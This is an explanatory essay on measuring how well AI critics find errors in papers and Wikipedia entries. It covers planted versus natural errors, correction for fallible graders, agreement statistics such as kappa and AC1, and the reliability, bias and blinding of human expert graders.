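Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones because they often clash with the text around them. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a language model inserted contradictions into AI papers, and human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. A natural error may agree with everything else on the page, as did the Gunpowder Plot entry's mistake about which sheriff was involved. A critic could hardly have found that mistake without knowing the history or opening another source.

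Teo and colleagues' review system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. They also ran it on papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint site because of an error, and it identified the stated error in 16% of them, or 26% with a looser standard for a match.

Factors other than planting may explain part of this gap. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers, and some of the withdrawal notes were too vague to match against a review. Still, a drop this large is a good reason not to assume that recall on planted errors carries over to natural ones.

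Planted errors can also be harder than natural ones. *FLAWS*, for example, deliberately removed the easy errors. Natural errors include many typos and arithmetic mistakes that a test designer might think too trivial to plant.

The score also depends on the mix of error types. Zubeldia and colleagues planted roughly equal numbers of four types of error in their astrophysics papers. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, found 47% of the errors about what a cited paper says, 74% of the mathematical errors, 80% of the numerical errors and 82% of the rest, or 71% overall. If 70% of the errors in real articles were about citations and 10% were of each other type, Skepthical would find only 56%. Nobody has good figures for the real mix, but Nakken and colleagues found errors in a fifth of the references in a surgical journal, which suggests that citation errors are common.

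Litvak suggests estimating the mix from the critics' own results. If a critic catches 10% of planted errors of some type, one assumes that the real number of such errors is ten times the number it finds. But this doesn't work for types that no critic catches, such as some of his deletions.

For Wikipedia entries, a grader could reinsert errors that editors have already corrected. The "four snookers" that an editor introduced by misreading "foul shots" would make a good planted error, because a person really made that mistake. The critic must not be able to open the live entry, or it could find the error by comparing the two versions.

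### Correcting for a fallible grader

Every score so far assumes that the verdicts are correct. A grader who sometimes accepts wrong criticisms and rejects right ones will usually report the wrong precision, even with a huge sample. If the grader's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct for them.

Sensitivity is the share of right criticisms that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong criticisms that the grader rejects. The criticisms a grader accepts are a mixture of right ones and wrong ones that got through:

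observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take an invented grader who accepts 95% of right criticisms but rejects only 70% of wrong ones. If this grader reports a precision of 68%, the true share is (0.68 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.38/0.65, or about 58%. To check this, imagine 100 criticisms of which 58 are right. The grader accepts about 55 of the right ones and about 13 of the 42 wrong ones, which makes 68. (This says nothing about Bayer, whose error rates nobody has measured.)

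The same grader would understate the precision of a very good critic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the critic's true precision equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 86% for the invented grader. The grader overstates precision below that point and understates it above.

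The correction also works for recall, since someone has to judge whether a review mentions a planted error. The AI grader that Teo and colleagues used recognised 86.8% of their system's correct detections and almost never reported a detection on an unaltered paper. If those rates held throughout, a measured recall of 70% would mean a true recall of about 81%.

In practice, a grader's sensitivity and specificity are estimated from criticisms whose correct verdicts are already known, which adds uncertainty to the corrected score. If the invented grader's rates came from 100 right and 100 wrong criticisms, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 36% to 77%, compared with 55% to 79% before the correction. The corrected figure is less biased but much less precise, and an editor still can't use it to identify which of the accepted criticisms are wrong.

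### When the correction fails

The formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. A grader with these rates accepts right and wrong criticisms equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true share of right criticisms. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the result.

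The formula can also give impossible answers. If the invented grader accepted only 25% of a critic's criticisms, the corrected share would be negative, because this grader should accept 30% even if every criticism were wrong. Chance or a wrong estimate of specificity could cause this. Kim and colleagues, who used the formula to estimate how often two reviewers made the same point, set negative results to zero. This is reasonable when the shortfall is small, but a large one suggests that the estimated rates don't apply.

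In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader reported no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, and human reviewers then confirmed 23. No correction could have fixed the grader's result, because the formula gives zero or less when nothing is flagged, whatever the grader's sensitivity. The study also warns against measuring error rates on one unit and applying them to another. For example, a grader's sensitivity for single claims shouldn't be used to correct a score for whole criticisms.

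The most dangerous failure occurs when comparing two critics, because the error can look like an ordinary result. Suppose two critics are both right 60% of the time, but one writes so fluently that the invented grader rejects only 60% of its wrong criticisms, compared with 80% of the other's. The grader will score the fluent critic at 73% and the other at 65%. Correcting both scores with the average specificity of 70% gives 66% and 54%, which widens the gap from 8 points to 12 even though the critics are equally accurate.

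Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an AI grader of exam answers can have different error rates for different models. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.18 for one model's answers and 1.53 for another's. In the more troublesome of the two subjects he studied closely, using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Measuring the grader's error rates separately for each critic fixes this, but it takes about twice as many criticisms with known verdicts.

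## How is agreement between graders measured?

To correct a score for a grader's mistakes, researchers need criticisms whose correct verdicts are already known, and few studies have many of these. Studies more commonly have two graders judge the same criticisms separately and report how often they agree. Low agreement suggests that the score depends on who did the grading.

"Agreement" can mean agreement between the critic and a grader, which measures the critic, or agreement between two graders, which helps to show how far to trust that measurement. For example, Bayer agreed with the critic, ChatGPT, by accepting its criticism of Wikipedia's fourpence entry, but a second grader, Wehwalt, disagreed with Bayer and replied that the entry contained no error.

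The comparison between critic and grader is one-sided because a critic lists only suspected errors. All 56 of ChatGPT's verdicts were in effect "this is an error", and Bayer agreed with 38 of them. That 68% agreement rate is the same as ChatGPT's precision, and it leaves out every sentence ChatGPT did not flag. Including those sentences would require giving the critic and the grader the same list of statements from an article, sound ones among them, and asking both for a verdict on each.

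Statistics designed for two graders can mislead when applied to a list on which the critic calls every item an error. Cohen's kappa, the most common of these statistics, is zero whenever one party gives every item the same label and the other party's labels vary. It is therefore zero whether the critic's precision is 10% or 90%, and a reader might take that to mean the critic was guessing. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that draws on social media comments, reports a kappa of 0.000 for samples in which one human annotator gave every item the same label.

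### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the number of criticisms on which two graders gave the same verdict, divided by the number they both graded. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when both graders give the same verdict most of the time. For example, two graders who each approve 95% of criticisms at random will agree about 90% of the time.

Kappa tries to remove the agreement that chance would produce:

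kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. When there are only two possible verdicts, and the graders approve shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the criticisms,

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

In the study of Nature-family papers, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist grade the criticisms of 27 of the 82 papers, so two people judged each of 908 criticisms. Human reviewers wrote 568 of these. The two scientists gave the same verdict on correctness for 84.7% of the human-written criticisms, but kappa was only 0.12.

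Working backwards from those two figures shows why. Rearranging the formula gives an expected agreement of 1 − (1 − 0.847)/(1 − 0.12), or about 83%. If both scientists approved the same share *p*, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² must equal that expected agreement, so *p* is about 90.4%. With approval rates that high, chance alone would produce about 83% agreement, and the scientists exceeded that by only two percentage points out of a possible 17.

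### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced a coefficient called AC1 as a more stable alternative. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. For two verdicts,

expected agreement = 2*π*(1 − *π*)

where *π* is the average of the two graders' approval rates. The idea is that graders guess on only some of the items. A guess between two verdicts matches the other grader's verdict half the time. Gwet estimates the share of items that involve guessing as 4*π*(1 − *π*), which is 100% when the graders approve half of everything and falls to zero when they approve everything. Half of that share is the expected agreement.

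With *π* at 90.4%, expected agreement is about 17%, and AC1 is (0.847 − 0.174)/(1 − 0.174), or 0.81. Kappa for the same 568 pairs of verdicts is 0.12.

Kim and colleagues describe the first as "slight" agreement and the second as "almost perfect", using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* mentions that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary. Landis and Koch also designed the bands for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls applying them to AC1 inappropriate. It seems best to ignore the labels.

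### What the scientists agreed on

The counts behind the coefficients are more informative, and most of them follow from totals that Kim and colleagues published.

| | Human-written criticisms | AI-written criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists said "correct" | 470 | 273 |
| Both said "not correct" | 11 | 25 |
| They disagreed | 87 | 42 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
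| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Chance that one scientist's rejection was shared by the other | 20% | 54% |

The last row is calculated from the counts. The scientists rejected human-written criticisms 109 times (twice for each of the 11 that both scientists rejected and once for each of the 87 they disagreed on). In 22 of those 109 cases (20%), the other scientist also rejected the criticism. If they had rejected criticisms at random, the figure would have been about 10%.

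The scientists therefore agreed fairly well on how many of the human reviewers' criticisms were correct, but poorly on which ones were wrong. The shares they judged correct must have been within about six percentage points of each other, because a larger gap would have pushed kappa above 0.12. These verdicts are of some use for comparing reviewers by their share of correct criticisms, but an editor who wanted to discard the incorrect ones would have received very different lists from the two scientists.

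The AI-written column is more relevant to grading AI critiques, and it shows higher agreement. Percent agreement and AC1 are only three points higher than for human-written criticisms, but kappa is about four times as high because a much larger share of the scientists' rejections matched. For AI-written criticisms, 54% of rejections matched, compared with about 14% expected by chance.

The difference may come from how the criticisms were written. The scientists were told to mark a criticism "not correct" if they had even slight doubt about it, including about whether it was clearly stated, and they had no training session beforehand. They might disagree about whether a human reviewer's question or loose remark was clear enough. This is less likely with AI-written criticisms, because the AI reviewers had to state specific faults. Even so, nearly half of the rejections of AI-written criticisms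 were not shared by another scientist.

### Which coefficient to trust

The main complaint about kappa is that it becomes unstable when one verdict is rare. If both graders had rejected ten of the 87 human-written criticisms they disagreed on, percent agreement would have risen from 84.7% to 86.4% and AC1 from 0.81 to 0.83, but kappa would have more than doubled, to 0.28.

Kappa can be low even when graders agree on almost every item, and small samples make this worse. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. They agreed on all 14 for another attribute, and the paper again reports 0.00, although kappa is undefined in that case because the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa can also be negative when agreement is high. If two graders each reject ten of 100 criticisms, but never the same one, they agree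 on 80% and kappa is −0.11. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports the same kappa for one of its quality ratings, even though the annotators gave identical marks 78.6% of the time.

Kappa can also rise when graders differ more in strictness, a less familiar problem that *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* describes. Suppose two graders agree on 60 of 100 criticisms. If the first approves 60 and the second approves 70, kappa is 0.13. If the second is much harsher and approves only 30, kappa is 0.26, even though the two agree just as often.

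A low kappa with high agreement usually contains some information. With the 13 models out of 14, the raters never agreed on an exception, so the data give no evidence that they could recognise the same one. Researchers often call this combination a "paradox" and set it aside, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out altogether because its sets of verdicts are lopsided by design. The right response is to collect more of the rare verdicts, or at least to report how few there were.

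*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations with several graders and two verdicts in which AC1 often varied less between samples than versions of kappa did. Gwet objects that kappa's expected chance agreement can be anything from 0 to 1, when it should never exceed one half, and *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* endorses this criticism. The objection makes sense if "chance" means tossing a coin between two verdicts, but less sense if careless graders tend to approve nearly everything.

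When most verdicts are the same, AC1 assumes that the graders guessed very little. If one grader approves every criticism without opening the paper and a scientist approves 90.4% of them, the two agree 90.4% of the time. Their AC1 is 0.89, higher than the 0.81 between two scientists who read the papers, while the kappa for the careless grader and the scientist is zero. Percent agreement, like AC1, gives the careless grader a high score. For grading critiques, this seems the most serious objection to AC1, because a tired grader is likely to approve plausible criticisms without reading the paper.

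Neither kappa nor AC1 measures chance agreement directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* explains that expected agreement comes from a model of how graders would have behaved without any real agreement, which nobody observes. The paper also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured rather than fixing kappa. Researchers who switch to AC1 after seeing a low kappa are therefore answering a different, easier question.

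The best solution is to publish the full table of verdicts, with one grader's verdicts in the rows and the other's in the columns. With three possible verdicts, including "undecidable", the table has nine cells. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer and see whether one grader was stricter than the other, which the totals for the Nature-family papers don't show. The table should use the verdicts from before the graders discussed their differences, since discussion tends to remove the disagreements the table is meant to record.

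Agreement should be reported in a separate table for each kind of critic, because a combined figure may not describe any of them well. Kim and colleagues' kappa is 0.28 for all 908 criticisms, but 0.12 for the human-written ones and 0.47 for the AI-written ones. If a report has room for only two numbers, percent agreement and the share of rejections that both graders made are easier to interpret than any coefficient.

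### More than two graders

Teams often assign each criticism to two or three graders from a larger group. Krippendorff's alpha suits this arrangement because it works with any number of graders and allows for missing verdicts. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were shuffled at random among the criticisms. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

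Alpha can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others, so that ratings of 1 and 2 count as closer than ratings of 0 and 2. But like kappa, it can still be low when verdicts are lopsided. For the human-written criticisms of Nature-family papers, alpha and kappa are both 0.12. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement as well as alpha and kappa, because AI judges that nearly always answer "no" can agree often and still get a low coefficient.

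### Agreement about importance

The scientists agreed much less often about how much a criticism mattered than about whether it was correct. They agreed on correctness for 85.8% of all 908 criticisms. Of the 743 that both judged correct, they gave the same significance rating, on the three-level scale, to only 59.9%, and this figure was almost the same for human-written and AI-written criticisms. AC1 was also lower for significance, at 0.44 compared with 0.82 for correctness.

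A second scientist disagreed with the first on 14% of the verdicts on correctness and 40% of the ratings of significance. Kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, doesn't reflect this gap. It is 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance, because the significance ratings were spread more evenly and chance would produce only about 42% agreement. Compared with chance, then, the scientists did no worse on significance. But the disagreement rates matter more to someone calculating a score, because they show how often a second grader would have entered something different.

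A score weighted by importance can change a great deal as a result. In the earlier example, six right criticisms had a weight of 1 each and four wrong ones a weight of 3, which gave a weighted precision of 33%. Suppose a second grader accepts all ten verdicts but raises the weight of two right criticisms to 3 and lowers the weight of two wrong ones to 1. Weighted precision is then 10/18, or 56%.

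In a longer list, some of these changes would cancel out, unless one grader consistently cares about a kind of error that the other thinks is trivial. Disagreements would also do less damage if most were between neighbouring levels, but a simple percentage of agreement can't show how far apart the grades were. In the study of geospatial models, when raters disagreed about how easy a model was to access, they always differed by one level, and a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses was 0.91.

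When graders disagree, the usual remedy is to average their ratings. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.57 for single annotators' marks on a scale from 0 to 4, which is below the level Krippendorff considers reliable, and a reliability of 0.80 for a panel's average mark. By a standard formula, the average of *k* graders has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one grader. If *r* is 0.57, it takes three graders to reach 0.80. Someone with a limited budget could reasonably have one or two people check whether the criticisms are right and spend the rest on extra opinions about importance. Publishing the weighted score under each grader's own weights would also help readers see how much it varies.

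### When both graders are wrong

Disagreement between graders sets a minimum for the number of mistakes. If each of the 87 disputed human-written criticisms was either correct or not, one of the two scientists must have been wrong about it, so at least 87 of their 1,136 verdicts (about 8%) were mistaken.

Graders can agree and still be wrong. Two graders who looked up only Polybius would both have upheld ChatGPT's false criticism of the Siege of Tunis entry. Percent agreement, kappa, AC1 and alpha would all have counted their shared error as agreement.

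## How reliable are human experts as graders, and who checks them?

To measure a grader's accuracy directly, rather than by agreement with another grader, evaluators need claims whose correct verdicts are already known. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid such claims among the ones they checked. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly when working alone and 90.9% after reviewing objections from three AI systems in turn.

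The first figure sounds worse than it probably is, and the AI systems may not deserve all the credit for the second.

### The experts and the test items

The specialists were PhD students with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in their area. Their fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Huang and colleagues chose students over professors because, in a trial run, senior researchers had often missed fine details. Each specialist wrote six research questions, AI systems answered them with long reports, and the specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main test set contains 15 reports, which suggests there were only five specialists.

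A report can contain hundreds of claims, so each specialist checked about 40 per report. Claims were more likely to be sampled if they were central to the report's argument or if an automatic checker had flagged them as doubtful. The specialists earned an average of about $30 an hour and knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test, so carelessness is unlikely to explain much of the result.

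About a quarter of the claims were test items. To make an unsupported one, Huang and colleagues took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error. They had to confirm only that their change had made the sentence wrong, which takes much less expertise than checking an unfamiliar claim from scratch. They modelled the errors on mistakes that AI research tools had made in the trial run, and sorted them by the stage of research at which they arise:

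- **Collecting evidence.** A report credited one finding about antibiotic resistance genes to a 2025 paper by Guo and another to a 2012 paper by Forsberg. The altered sentence swapped the two papers.
- **Analysing it.** A report put the frequency of resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered sentence put it at one per 300.
- **Generalising from it.** A study of 245 Duolingo users found that perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores. In the altered sentence it was the primary factor.

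For the supported test items, they looked for sentences with an explicit citation and a narrow claim, such as a single statistic. A language model checked that the cited source backed the sentence, and a person then confirmed this. They planned to have one supported item for every four unsupported ones, but the final set has 23 supported items and 120 unsupported ones.

### What the 60.8% measures

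Marking every test item "unsupported" without reading it would have scored 84% (120 of 143). The specialists' score of 60.8% (87 of 143) therefore mostly measures how many introduced errors they caught. It provides little evidence about how they treated sound claims, which were much more common in the rest of their work. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported.

Huang and colleagues report that the specialists were right on 61% of items, but they don't give separate figures for the 23 supported items and the 120 altered sentences. The specialists' accuracy on an ordinary mix of claims, 73% of them supported, depends on that breakdown. If they were equally accurate on both kinds of item, they would also be right on 61% of ordinary claims. If they recognised all 23 supported items, they must have caught 64 of the 120 altered sentences, or 53%, and would be right on about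 87% of ordinary claims (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.53). The true figure is probably nearer to 87%, because a person who overlooks an error will usually mark the sentence as supported.

Even on the more favorable reading, the specialists missed nearly half of the errors, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a single expert. A grader who missed errors in a critique at that rate would uphold many wrong criticisms and overstate the critic's precision. The specialists also reported high confidence in their unaided verdicts, so asking them how sure they were wouldn't have exposed the problem.

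Anyone who copies the method should mix right and wrong test items in roughly the proportions expected in the real work, and report accuracy on each kind separately, because correcting for a fallible grader requires both rates. The correction also requires more than 23 supported items, since even a perfect score on 23 has a 95% interval that reaches down to 86%.

### Audit-then-Score

Researchers usually ask experts to label a set of claims once, then score AI systems by how often they match the labels. A system that correctly disagrees with an expert's mistake is marked wrong. Huang and colleagues propose a different order of work, called Audit-then-Score.

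1. Experts label every claim on their own.
2. An AI system, the challenger, checks the same claims. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor compares the challenger's case with the reasons for the existing label and decides which is stronger.
4. If the challenger's case is stronger, the label and its recorded reasons change.
5. Only then do the researchers score the challenger, using the revised labels.

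A challenger can lose in step 3 even when a source appears to support its position. One AI-written report said that some researchers train special models to score long texts. DeepFact-Eval, a verifier that Huang and colleagues built, marked this claim as supported because the cited paper attributes such a model to an earlier study. A human grader found that the earlier study had used existing language models as judges rather than training its own.

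In the experiment, the specialists audited challenges to their own labels. They didn't know how good each challenger was, and their instructions warned that both the AI verdicts and their own could be wrong. The first challenger was SmolAgents, an existing research agent running on GPT-4.1, and the others were two versions of DeepFact-Eval.

| Round | Challenger | Accuracy on test items | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
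|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The whole project took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim, including 323 claims that the researchers' own team labelled. On the test set, the three audits together took about half as much expert time as the unaided first round of labelling. A team with less money could audit only some of the disputes. When Huang and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions using a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round, final accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.2% using a quarter.

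### What the experts did with the AI's verdicts

Huang and colleagues also published how often the experts and the AI were right before and after an audit. The totals match those from the first audit round, and the counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Expert alone | AI | Expert after audit | Share | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
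| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

Experts adopted a correct AI verdict in 32 of the 40 cases (80%) where they had been wrong, and a wrong AI verdict in 4 of the 23 cases (17%) where they had been right. If they had always deferred to the AI, both figures would have been 100%, so they were evidently weighing the evidence.

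The experts also did better than the AI alone. SmolAgents gave the right verdict on 104 of the 143 items (73%), and the experts were right on 115 (80%) after auditing it. This comparison is a fairer test of their contribution than the rise from 60.8%, because a researcher who already has the AI verdicts needs to know what the expert adds.

The experts still had 28 items wrong after the first audit. The AI was also wrong on 16 of them, and a dispute normally opens only when the two verdicts differ. More than half of the remaining mistakes therefore never came up for discussion.

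### How much of the improvement came from auditing?

Huang and colleagues wrote the test items themselves, so the items could have been flawed. About a month after the last audit, they showed the specialists how they had made each item and asked whether the intended verdict was right. The specialists agreed in 99.3% of cases. This is good evidence that the intended verdicts were correct, but it doesn't show that the altered sentences resemble the errors in real reports.

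Repeated exposure is a bigger problem. The specialists could return to the same claims over four rounds, and no comparison group rechecked them without AI help. People can improve at this kind of work with practice alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a pool of paid online workers checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The pool's unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in a later one, after more practice. A gain of that size would account for a good part of the specialists' improvement, but not for the 20-point jump in the first audit alone.

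The mix of test items could also have exaggerated the improvement. Because 84% of the items were unsupported, specialists who became more suspicious of every claim would have scored higher, even if they had also begun to reject supported ones. Separate accuracy figures for the 23 supported items would show whether this happened.

The labels may also drift towards the challengers' habits, and studies of other labelling tasks give reason to take this seriously. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labelled transcripts with and without suggestions from a language model. Their labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar shift among 410 online workers who sorted quotations by theme. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster. When the researchers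 used the resulting labels to score language models, the models appeared to do better.

Those were largely matters of interpretation, where a suggestion can change a label without making it more correct. The DeepFact test items had fixed answers, so the experts' improvement on them can't be mere agreement with the AI. But the other 478 claims in the test set have no fixed answers, so nobody can tell whether a revised label was corrected or just moved toward the AI's view. DeepFact-Eval helped to revise those labels and then came first when Huang and colleagues used them to rank verifiers. Several of the competing verifiers were never used to challenge the labels. Being used as a challenger didn't guarantee a good score, though. SmolAgents was also a challenger but matched only 68.8% of the labels, while DeepFact-Eval matched 83.4% with the same language model.

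Huang and colleagues plan to guard against drift by keeping every version of the labels, publishing a log of changes, and monitoring accuracy on hidden test items. They will also call the experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. Letting rival verifiers submit challenges before the next ranking would help.

### Who should do the grading?

The article's author often knows things that an outsider would take hours to find, such as which source a sentence came from and why it contains a particular qualification. But the author also has a reputation to protect. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects authors' judgment of reviews. At NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, they asked people to rate the quality of reviews on a seven-point scale. They then compared each author's ratings of two reviews of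 the same paper, one favouring acceptance and the other rejection. To exclude real differences in quality, they used only pairs of similar length that other people had rated within a point of each other.

In 418 such pairs, the authors rated the unfavourable review 1.4 points lower on average, although their ratings had no effect on whether the conference accepted the paper. They also rated the unfavourable reviews 1.3 points lower on a five-point scale for how well supported they were. Judging whether a source contains a figure leaves less room for bias than rating quality, but it still seems wise to ask the author for documents and explanations and leave the verdict to someone else.

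The critic's developer knows how the system tends to fail, for example by misreading a page's code, and could diagnose false alarms quickly. But the developer wants a high score, as did Bianchi and colleagues, who graded their own checker's output. The closest evidence on how much this matters comes from studies of tools that predict whether a person will be violent. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared studies by the tools' designers with independent ones. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper about one such tool, Singh and colleagues found that predictive validity was two times higher when the designers did the evaluation and that conflicts of interest routinely went unreported.

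Bias need not explain the whole difference. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* points out that designers often have specialised expertise with their own instrument, though it still calls for independent replication. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* excluded designers' studies from its primary analysis, which removed nine of 36 studies, including all the evidence on two of the tools. For a new AI critic, the developer's own results may also be the only evidence, and they are worth reading as long as the conflict of interest is clear.

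Outside specialists are the obvious alternative, but their knowledge can be very narrow. The trial run for DeepFact included two groups that an outsider would consider experts on language models. One specialized in training models by reinforcement learning, and the other in models that look up documents before answering. Each group was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on the other's specialty.

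Specialists may also be rivals, friends or former students of the author. The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* (2024) describes this problem in ERROR, a University of Bern programme that pays people to find mistakes in published papers. Few potential reviewers have both the technical expertise and no conflict of interest, and differences in seniority may discourage some of those who do.

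A generalist usually has no stake in the article, and checking many claims requires only careful reading of a source. In the study by Jain and colleagues, online workers who had passed a general competence filter but had no particular skill at fact-checking were right 75.1% of the time. This doesn't show that they are better than the DeepFact specialists, because they were checking ordinary chatbot answers with a different mix of true and false claims. They were also scored against the answers of other human raters, whom the researchers considered more reliable.

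Skill at checking sources may matter more than a degree. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians with PhDs, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students judge the reliability of websites. The historians and students were often misled by features that a site's owner can easily manipulate, and the fact-checkers did better. The groups were small, and the historians would presumably have had the advantage if the task had been to judge claims about history.

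For most critiques, an experienced generalist could check what the article and its sources contain, and refer claims that depend on a field's methods or customs to a specialist. For example, the criticism of the CERN paper for not releasing its analysis needed a physicist to assess it, because it would have looked reasonable from the documents alone.

### Blinding and the order of work

Blinding means hiding information that could influence the grader, such as who made a criticism. Huang and colleagues used it for cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with expert labels in older collections of claims. In 12 of the 29 disagreements in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the evidence that came with the label didn't justify it. For example, one label accepted the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind it found no convincing link with common variants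 of the gene, but it did find a rare mutation more often in patients than in healthy people.

For the other 17, experts saw the two sets of reasons and evidence without knowing which came from the AI. They couldn't settle seven and sided with DeepFact-Eval on four of the remaining ten. In another collection, ExpertQA, experts regraded 30 disputed claims without seeing either verdict and sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. But they were allowed to use language models, which may have had similar tendencies to DeepFact-Eval.

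A critique's style can reveal that an AI system wrote it, and its length can impress a grader. Goldberg and colleagues lengthened ten peer reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by adding repetition and other filler. People who saw the padded versions rated them 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Giving graders a list of the critique's claims in uniform wording, with the original available for context, should reduce both problems.

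What graders see before deciding also affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues gave workers different parts of an AI verifier's output for the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. Workers were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the verifier's search results and quotations from sources. This evidence helped them when the verifier's own verdict was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the verifier's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the verdict was right but lowered it significantly when the verdict was wrong, with no clear gain overall. In the later wave, practised workers no longer benefited from the quotations, and seeing the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

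The DeepFact specialists also saw verdicts and reasons, but in the first audit they rarely gave up a correct answer, possibly because they had already committed to a verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced their reliance on AI advice. A grader will know that the critic objects to a sentence, but can still read the article and its source and write down a provisional verdict before reading the critic's argument.

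### Second graders and published reasons

A second grader helps only if they work independently. In the DeepFact trial run, a second grader whose field didn't quite match the report's topic often deferred to the first. This raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. The second grader should therefore not see the first one's verdict until both have finished.

Adding more graders brings limited gains. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 verdicts per sentence, and taking the majority raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five graders were each right 75.1% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, so the workers evidently tended to go wrong on the same sentences. In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues tested a rule that a second auditor, in this case an AI system, had to approve every change. Final accuracy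 was 90.2% with the rule, compared with 90.9% without it.

Publishing the reasons for each verdict lets other people find mistakes that the graders missed. Bayer's links let a reader follow up the criticism about Chris Pratt after Bayer had marked it inconclusive. By contrast, the disputes over ExpertQA were hard to settle because nobody had recorded why the original experts chose their labels. A passage and a page number would have been enough to settle many of them.

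### A right of reply

In the ERROR programme, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a reviewer looks for mistakes and writes a report. A supervisor evaluates the findings and sends them to the authors for a response. The programme then publishes a summary that can recommend anything from a small correction to a retraction.

The supervisor is needed because reviewers and authors have opposing financial incentives. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers earn bonuses of up to 2,500 Swiss francs, with more for bigger errors. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Participation is voluntary, and by October 2024 authors had agreed for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. Those who agreed may well be the most confident in their work. A grader of AI critiques can avoid this problem by offering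 every author a reply and grading the critique whether or not they consent.

A reply helps only if graders are willing to change their minds. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether reviewers do so in a study of 108 researchers. Some scored a flawed version of a paper, then revised their scores after seeing a corrected one. If they had stuck to their first impressions, their final scores would have been lower than the comparison group's. The study found no significant difference, and the estimated effect was close to zero.

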